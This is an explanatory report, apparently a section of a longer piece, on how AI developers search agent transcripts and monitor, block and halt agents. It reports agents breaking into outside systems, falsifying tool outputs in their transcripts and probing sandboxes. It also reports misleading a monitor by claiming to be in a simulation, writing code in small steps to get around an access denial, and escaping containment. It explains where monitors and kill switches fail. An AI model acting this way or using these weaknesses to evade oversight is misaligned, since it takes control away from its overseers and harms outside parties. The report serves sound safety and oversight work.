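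Anthropic's second search was far wider, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, practice tasks from training, and the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

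Finding all four is a small but useful check on the search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what these four looked like. The result is fairly good evidence that few similar break-ins remain in those records, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. Someone looking for break-ins could easily miss a form containing a false statement, like the tip to the Philadelphia police.

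OpenAI's review, which found the Medicare entry, was larger and spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A filter for internet access works well when agents are supposed to be offline, because any contact with a real website is suspicious. It would have been little help with the Medicare run, because OpenAI had asked that agent to look up published statistics. To recognise the intrusion, a reviewer had to look at what the agent sent to the government server and see that it was a command rather than an ordinary request.

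### Why rare cases need several stages

Suppose one transcript in a million records real harm. A collection of 481 million would then contain 481 harmful runs. A monitor with 90% recall would flag about 433 of them, but its false alarms would make it less useful than that figure suggests. In the table, a reviewer is assumed to need ten minutes to check each flag and to work 2,000 hours a year.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Time to check them all |
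|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 million | 1 in 11,100 | 400 working years |
| 0.1% | 481,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 40 working years |
| 0.01% | 48,100 | 1 in 112 | 4 working years |
| 0.001% | 4,810 | 1 in 12 | 5 months |

Harmful transcripts are so rare that if a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, an excellent rate for most purposes, more than 99.9% of its flags would be wrong. People who check hundreds of false alarms in a row also tend to become careless, so they may miss some of the real cases.

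Serious cases can be much rarer than one in a million. The four incidents in Anthropic's second search involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. At that rate, even a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would produce 481 false alarms for seven real cases.

Adding a first stage that costs little to run makes the number of false alarms manageable. If it passes on 9.2 million transcripts and a model then wrongly flags one in a thousand of those, people have about 9,200 false alarms to check, which is around nine months' work for one person. The true number is probably higher, because the first stage has removed the easy transcripts. The harmless ones that remain are more similar to the harmful ones, so the model will make more mistakes on them than on a random selection.

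Each stage also misses some harmful runs. If the first stage keeps 95% of them and the second catches 90% of those, the review as a whole catches 85.5%. Misses at the first stage are more dangerous, because no model or person will look at those transcripts again. The first filter should therefore pass too many transcripts rather than too few.

Reviewers see every false positive a monitor produces but none of the cases it misses, so it is tempting to focus on reducing false positives. When UK AISI searched its own test transcripts for cheating, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. UK AISI treats the resulting counts as a lower bound, which is wise because the cases people find by hand are likely to be the obvious ones.

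### How often to search

Suppose a company searches all its transcripts every *T* days, and each search has a recall of *r*. A harmful action happens at a random time between two searches, so the next search comes *T*/2 days later on average. If that search misses the run, the company has to wait another *T* days for the next attempt. When each search has the same independent chance of success, finding the run takes 1/*r* searches on average. The first comes after *T*/2 days and the other 1/*r* − 1 take *T* days each:

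average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*r* − 1) = *T*(1/*r* − 1/2)

With a search every 30 days and 50% recall, the average delay is 30 × (2 − 0.5), or 45 days. Searching daily at the same recall reduces it to 1.5 days.

| Time between searches | 10% recall | 50% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5 days | 1.5 days | 0.6 days |
| 7 days | 66.5 days | 10.5 days | 4.3 days |
| 30 days | 285 days | 45 days | 18.3 days |
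| 90 days | 855 days | 135 days | 55 days |

On these assumptions, a daily search that catches one case in ten finds the average case in about half the time of a monthly search that catches nine in ten. Searching more often can therefore make up for a lot of missed cases, though reading every transcript daily involves about 30 times as much reading as doing so monthly. The formula leaves out the time people need to confirm a flag.

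It also assumes that every search covers the old transcripts again. If a company searches only new transcripts to save money, or deletes transcripts after 30 days and searches monthly, each run is searched only once. At 50% recall, half the harmful runs would then never be found. The other half would have an average delay of only 15 days, so the company's figures would look three times better than if it had kept its old transcripts and continued searching them. With monthly searches and 90 days of transcripts, each run is searched three times and one in eight harmful runs is never found.

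### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

A company can also review each session soon after it ends. OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a version of GPT-5.4 reads the whole session, including the chain of thought and the results of each tool call. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity, and it sends suspicious cases to people.

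Over five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. Many were caused by staff deliberately testing the system. Outside those tests, it raised no alerts of the highest severity. The system did not cover a small share of traffic, less than 0.1%, mostly in custom or local setups. Even so, 0.1% of 30 million sessions would be 30,000, and unusual setups may well be riskier than standard ones.

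After receiving an "Access is denied" error, one agent that the system caught tried several ways around the restriction and built a piece of code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually gave up and followed the rules. A reader with the whole session can recognise this pattern much more easily than a program that checks one action at a time. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Changing the wording made similar cases less frequent but did not end them.

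The monitor's recall is unknown. It flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so their reports are weak evidence of how well the monitor catches well-hidden cases. According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test with agents that tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

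Fast review can detect harm only in the activities it covers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later were taking cybersecurity tests, on which OpenAI did not run monitors of this type. Reviewing records only after a session ends can also delay discovery when sessions are long. Anthropic's longest break-in run involved 34 hours of active work, so a review half an hour after it ended would have come well over a day after the agent's first actions.

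### Mistakes that every search repeats

The formula for the average delay fails if every search misses the same cases. Suppose a monitor always catches half of the harmful runs and never catches the other half. Its recall is 50%, so the formula gives an average delay of 45 days for monthly searches, but the company would find half the runs after an average of 15 days and never find the rest. Searching daily would shorten the 15 days to half a day but would still miss the other runs.

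Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind when it tried a new offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the records of the break-ins. In the run that published the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The agent had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Running the original version more often would most likely have produced the same wrong result each time.

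Removing the reasoning does not always help. In the run that scanned 9,000 systems, the monitor succeeded largely because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. The harm was hard to detect from the actions and results alone. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A careful reviewer would therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and check anything that either version flags, though this will produce more false alarms.

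Breaking the record into pieces may also help, because a monitor that reads a transcript from beginning to end risks adopting the agent's mistaken view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as probable signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

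Some blind spots come from the choice of which records to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, though it involved conversations rather than agents. Anthropic gave about 50,000 people access to its models to provide feedback for training. A setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous content on that traffic and the logging that would have sent it to reviewers. The raw transcripts existed, but someone had to think of looking at them. More frequent or more accurate ordinary reviews could not have uncovered the problem, because they did not include those transcripts.

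A random sample of transcripts would rarely contain a serious case, so a company can measure what a monitor misses by planting transcripts of known incidents among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor finds. The planted cases should include agents that misdescribe their actions, whether sincerely or conveniently, because Anthropic's monitor missed such cases. Anthropic is working to make that monitor more robust and, in the meantime, has added another with instructions aimed at similar incidents.

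### Written reasoning is becoming less dependable

Reviewers use the chain of thought to work out why an agent acted, and often to notice the act at all. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on pre-release tests of new models.

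*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. If this ability extends to planning, an agent could work out a fairly complicated action without leaving a written trace of its reasons, although mathematics problems are only indirect evidence of that.

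Newer models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

If reasoning becomes less useful, reviewers will have to rely more on what the agent did. AISI also tested this by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every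 escape that needed the most complicated actions.

Relying on any single part of a transcript is becoming riskier for reviewers. Written reasoning is still useful, since it exposed one incident in Anthropic's tests even as it hid another, and a long task gives an agent many opportunities to write something revealing. But finding nothing in that reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour in late 2026 than it was a year earlier. Older transcripts may also be easier to interpret than newer ones, so developers have a reason to retest a monitor with each new model.

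### What outside investigators found

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents behaved. The three researchers took no payment and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

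The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and they interviewed nine researchers at length. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI set the period and could remove any confidential information from the report. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

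Their work revealed much about the agents' motives and methods. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers.

Agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, with tool calls that appeared to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The falsified transcripts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had changed the records its graders and monitors read, unless the company meant other runs or a narrower kind of tampering.

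The investigators also checked whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their agents had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. A developer could similarly sample its agents' outgoing connections from the network logs and check that each has a transcript.

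The investigators had only a few days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, much as Anthropic's monitor had. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding the message board. At that price, reading the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's second stage would cost almost $3 billion, so only a few incidents can be analyzed in this depth.

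The investigation's limits matter as much as its findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from that one week. The message boards of May and June were therefore outside their task, as was the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. An outsider's review of those matters could have explained the most about why OpenAI did not act sooner.

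Companies can give outside reviewers access before an incident occurs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour in that report. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

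METR's agreement with Anthropic on the four break-ins is broader than the one with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. It allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with METR. These terms would let METR examine whether the four incidents were isolated.

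## Monitoring and stopping agents as they act

Even a review that runs half an hour after a session ends can only find harm that has already happened. Live monitoring can prevent some of that harm because it works while the agent is still running. Companies often combine several of the methods in this table.

| Method | What it works from | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
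| Human approval | A description of the next action | Before the action | People approve without reading |
| Automatic blocking | The next action and some context | Before the action | Software misjudges what the user allowed |
| Session monitoring | Actions, results and often reasoning across the run | Usually after several actions | The harm may already be complete |
| Alarm | A warning from a monitor or security tool | When a person responds | The person may be slow, unsure or unable to stop the agent |
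| Held action | A fixed delay before the action takes effect | During the delay | It achieves nothing unless someone checks in time |

### Asking a person first

The simplest method is to make the agent wait until a person approves its next action. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. That month, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for individual and team customers.

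According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that people had stopped reading them. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

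Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully.

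Many users turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them all, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, though they probably reject some because they prefer another approach rather than because they are worried about safety. Asking a person to approve one plan and a few irreversible steps is therefore likely to work better than asking them to approve 200 separate commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

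### Automatic checks before an action runs

The automatic check in Claude Code is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the user's project need no check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, this time reasoning before it decides.

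The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier, and removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile instructions. Removing the explanations avoids the problem in the malicious package case, where a monitor accepted the agent's claim that it was in a simulation. But the classifier also loses useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

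Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step greatly reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

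Results from other tests vary widely. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder outside test, in which researchers varied factors such as the level of risk and how much an action would affect. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions there, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones. Some of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did.

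Anthropic has changed the classifier since it published its first results. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These tests used different actions and sometimes different versions of the classifier, so none of the figures is a general miss rate. Auto mode appears to be good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but much less reliable at judging what the user meant to permit.

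### How false blocks accumulate

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% can still wrongly block at least one action in many tasks, because an agent may take hundreds of actions per task. If each harmless action has an independent chance *p* of being blocked, the chance of at least one false block in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 actions at 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

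| Harmless actions in the task | Average number of false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

False blocks probably cluster, because an agent doing unusual but legitimate work is likely to trigger several, while many routine tasks trigger none. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions had at least one block, justified or not.

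How much a false block disrupts a task depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistake usually leads to one extra attempt. If every block ended the session, false blocks would end more than half of all 200-action tasks. A company can therefore use a fairly sensitive check if the response to a block is mild, but needs a much more accurate one if a block ends the task.

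Letting an agent try again also gives a dangerous action several chances to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts passed. Auto mode therefore returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, it ends the program. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions on average.

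### Following a whole session

Checks on single actions can miss harm that develops over many steps. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to submit code to a public project from a sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. The agent spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and uploaded the code.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors whole sessions of the company's more capable models when they use tools during training and testing. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. The system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams to the most serious cases.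 OpenAI introduced the system after the Hugging Face incident and extended it to all use of its Astra models with tools.

OpenAI also offers session monitoring to customers who build their own agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor runs alongside the agent without pausing it, so an action may be finished before the monitor flags it. Stopping the session does not undo the action.

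What OpenAI's monitoring can do depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI can stop the agent if the connection preserves the context of the conversation in certain ways. With some other connections, it can only send an alert, and customers using its older Chat Completions interface do not get this monitoring. Even when an alert shows that OpenAI has registered a block, the customer must check that the agent's software has stopped.

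Long tasks often involve several agents, which makes sessions harder to monitor. The main agent writes the instructions for its subagents, so any task it assigns can look authorised to a monitor that reads only the subagent's session. Auto mode checks the assignment against the user's original request when the main agent hands it over, and checks the subagent's actions again before the subagent returns its results.

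### Alarms and the authority to stop

OpenAI staff received a security alert in June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An alarm may not reduce the harm an agent does if the people who receive it can't stop the agent or don't think they should.

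Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff have 30 minutes after one of the most serious alerts to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff now need evidence to let an activity continue, whereas the June test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. This change could matter more than a better monitor, because the June alert had already pointed staff to the right test.

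OpenAI can also halt jobs faster than before. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job running a model in the company's research infrastructure and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's other safeguards, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring also stops a training job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

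The 35 seconds cover only the halt itself. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring system, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. If both steps take the full time, the agent continues for about an hour before the halt begins.

Stopping an agent within an hour would cut short the long runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins, but the Medicare agent was in the portal for only about an hour. At the rate of the LiteLLM attack, an infected package would be downloaded roughly 47,000 times in an hour. Deleting a database can take seconds. When harm happens this quickly, an action has to be checked before the agent takes it.

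Stopping a model's output leaves its earlier work in place. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published could run on other people's computers even after the agent stopped. If an agent has started a program on an outside server, someone has to find and stop that program separately.

Stop mechanisms can fail too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI says that its stop system, Control Room, will keep working when other systems fail and will stop model output if Control Room goes down. This design is sensible for severe risks, but a fault in Control Room could interrupt a lot of harmless research.

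The people who respond to alarms also make mistakes. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. This would remove the wait for a human decision, but no one could catch a false alarm before work stopped.

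### Holding an action before it takes effect

A company can delay an agent's action to gain time to decide whether to allow it. For example, an agent might prepare a payment at noon that the bank will not send until the next morning. In the meantime, the agent can move on to other work, and a monitor or a person can cancel the payment.

If no one checks a held action before the delay ends, it still takes effect, so the delay has to be longer than the time people need to respond. Under OpenAI's targets, a 30-minute hold could expire just as the alert arrived, whereas a two-hour hold would leave staff time to investigate. A small company with nobody on duty at weekends might need to hold a Friday evening payment until Monday.

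Delaying an action works well at the end of a task, such as when an agent sends an email, publishes a file or deletes an account. It works poorly when the agent needs the result to continue. An agent looking up a train fare can't wait a day for each web page, and the price may have changed by the time it books. The owner of the affected system also has to apply the delay to every way of taking the action. Railway had a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but at first it didn't cover every way of deleting data.

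Holding an action before it takes effect could also give monitors that run alongside an agent more time to raise a warning. OpenAI's customer monitor may flag a transfer only after the money has gone, but if the bank held the transfer for two hours, the warning could arrive in time to stop it. OpenAI recommends that customers also require human approval for consequential actions, which has a similar effect but makes the agent wait for an answer.

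### Tests on past incidents

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tested whether their current monitors would have caught them. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran an automatic review system, a safeguard in its products, on some of the agents' runs and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

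An alert more than a day before a breach leaves enough time to prevent it, if someone acts. The 30-minute rule would have required staff to pause the agents almost a full day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Without such a rule, staff might have treated the alert as part of the test, as they did with the June alert.

Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. The monitors examine an agent's attempts to probe or leave a test environment, and if they flag one, they block the action, end the task and alert a person. The auto-mode classifier would have stopped two of the three main incidents. The cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three.

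That last result is of limited use because the agents were taking hacking tests, so a filter that blocks hacking would have prevented the incidents by preventing the tests. A monitor for such tests has to distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on an outsider. Anthropic therefore recommends giving the monitor a description of the systems the agent may attack and ending the exercise if the agent goes beyond them. Such a monitor could probably have recognised the attack on the real company that shared its name with the fictional target, if the description had identified the practice system by its address and not just by name.

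All of these results come from cases whose outcome the companies already knew. OpenAI had used findings from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall on the types of behaviour in the incident, and Anthropic built its live blocking monitor after discovering its first three incidents. Catching the cases that prompted a monitor's design is a minimum requirement. It is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

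Apollo's test of auto mode was better in this respect, because it included a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. This is evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But the attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, whereas the real incidents mostly involved agents trying too hard to complete a task.

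OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) combines tests on recorded incidents with simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are most useful for estimating the false alarm rate, because a test made up only of dangerous runs can't show how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

Training a model can also make monitoring it less effective over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites earlier OpenAI research that found that monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. The risk is greatest if a developer rewards a model for not triggering alarms, since the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. To avoid giving models that incentive, Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training.

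### What live monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its session monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies greatly between tasks. Checking every action with a powerful model would probably cost more, so OpenAI and Anthropic both start with a quick check and use more expensive ones only when it raises a concern. Anthropic says auto mode uses a small amount of extra computing per action, and the company no longer charges individual and team customers for this.

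Human approval takes little computing but a lot of time. An agent left to work overnight may stop at its first request for approval and still be waiting in the morning. Anthropic reports that among its business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more code changes. But people who choose auto mode may also be heavier users of agents, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

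Replacing manual approval with an automatic check can therefore save time and, at least in Anthropic's study, stop more dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. These figures have a similar limitation, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

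### Privacy

The privacy objections to keeping transcripts also apply to live monitoring, because a monitor that follows a whole session must process everything the agent handles. An employee who uses an agent for work all day may in effect be under constant observation. Live monitoring is more intrusive in this respect than occasionally searching stored records, because it covers every session whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

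One reply to privacy concerns about monitoring is that software does almost all the reading. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI argues that its monitoring of internal coding agents limits human review because staff see only the sessions that appear problematic. This protects privacy, but some flagged sessions will be false alarms, so staff will still read private material from people who did nothing wrong.

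A company can also give the monitor less information. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent reads, though a separate check scans them for hostile instructions. Withholding tool results works less well for a session monitor, which may need them to recognise what the agent has done.

Live checks don't require long-term storage, since software can assess an action and then discard the content. But discarding it makes alerts harder to investigate. OpenAI's alerts give at most a general category for the problem, and for customers with zero retention they may give no reason. A customer that hasn't kept its own records may not be able to tell whether such an alert was a false alarm.

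## Reporting deadlines and legal responsibility after late discovery

Once a company discovers that its agent has done harm, the law determines whom it must tell and how quickly, and who pays for the damage. Legislators wrote most of these rules for defective products, leaked personal data or catastrophes. As a result, many agent incidents fall outside all of them.

### Which reporting duties could apply

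| Rule and starting date | What triggers it | Deadline | What starts the clock | Internal or test agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice December 2027 or August 2028) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider, or sometimes the deployer, becomes aware | Only if the system is high-risk and on the EU market |
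| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (duties since August 2025) | Similar harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | Yes, in principle |
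| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Yes, in principle |
| GDPR (May 2018) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The organisation responsible for the data becomes aware | Yes, but the duty falls on that organisation |
| Australia's data-breach scheme (February 2018) | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspicion, then notice as soon as practicable | The organisation holding the information has reason to suspect a breach | Yes, but the duty falls on that organisation |

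The deadlines in the first row come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which still gives the original start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its original date may formally stand. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed part, and without it the reporting duty has little to apply to. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office will receive some of the reports directly, including those on systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

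Both companies have signed the voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet a separate duty in the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code covers a model's whole life, which suggests it includes training. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the rules don't cover an experimental model it never meant to release, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

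California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, but it sets a high threshold for harm. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the break-ins of 2026 clearly meets the conditions for reporting.

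The two data protection laws have a much lower threshold for harm, but they put the duty to report on whoever is responsible for the data. If an agent copies patient records from a clinic's server, the clinic has to notify the regulator, and its deadline starts only when it learns of the breach. The agent's developer may have known for weeks by then. It could acquire its own duties over any personal data it now holds, but neither law requires it to tell the clinic what its agent did.

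In the Medicare case, none of the six rules appear to have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything. The agent took no personal records, as far as anyone has found, and nobody was hurt. The rules written for AI also require reports to an authority, not to the owner of the affected system. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the entry to an official in California within 15 days, the Australian agency might not have learned of the flaw on its server.

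### Why a company that does not look is never late

Almost all of these reporting deadlines start running when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that does not search its transcripts can therefore comply with them even if it misses every harmful run.

Whether a company meets a deadline of this kind also has little to do with the total delay between incident and notification. Anthropic had identified its three main break-ins by 24 July and wrote to the affected organisations three days later, which would roughly have met a 72-hour deadline. But the earliest incident dated from April, so at least 88 days had passed by the time it wrote. OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare entry, slightly sooner, but would have missed the same deadline by 26 days.

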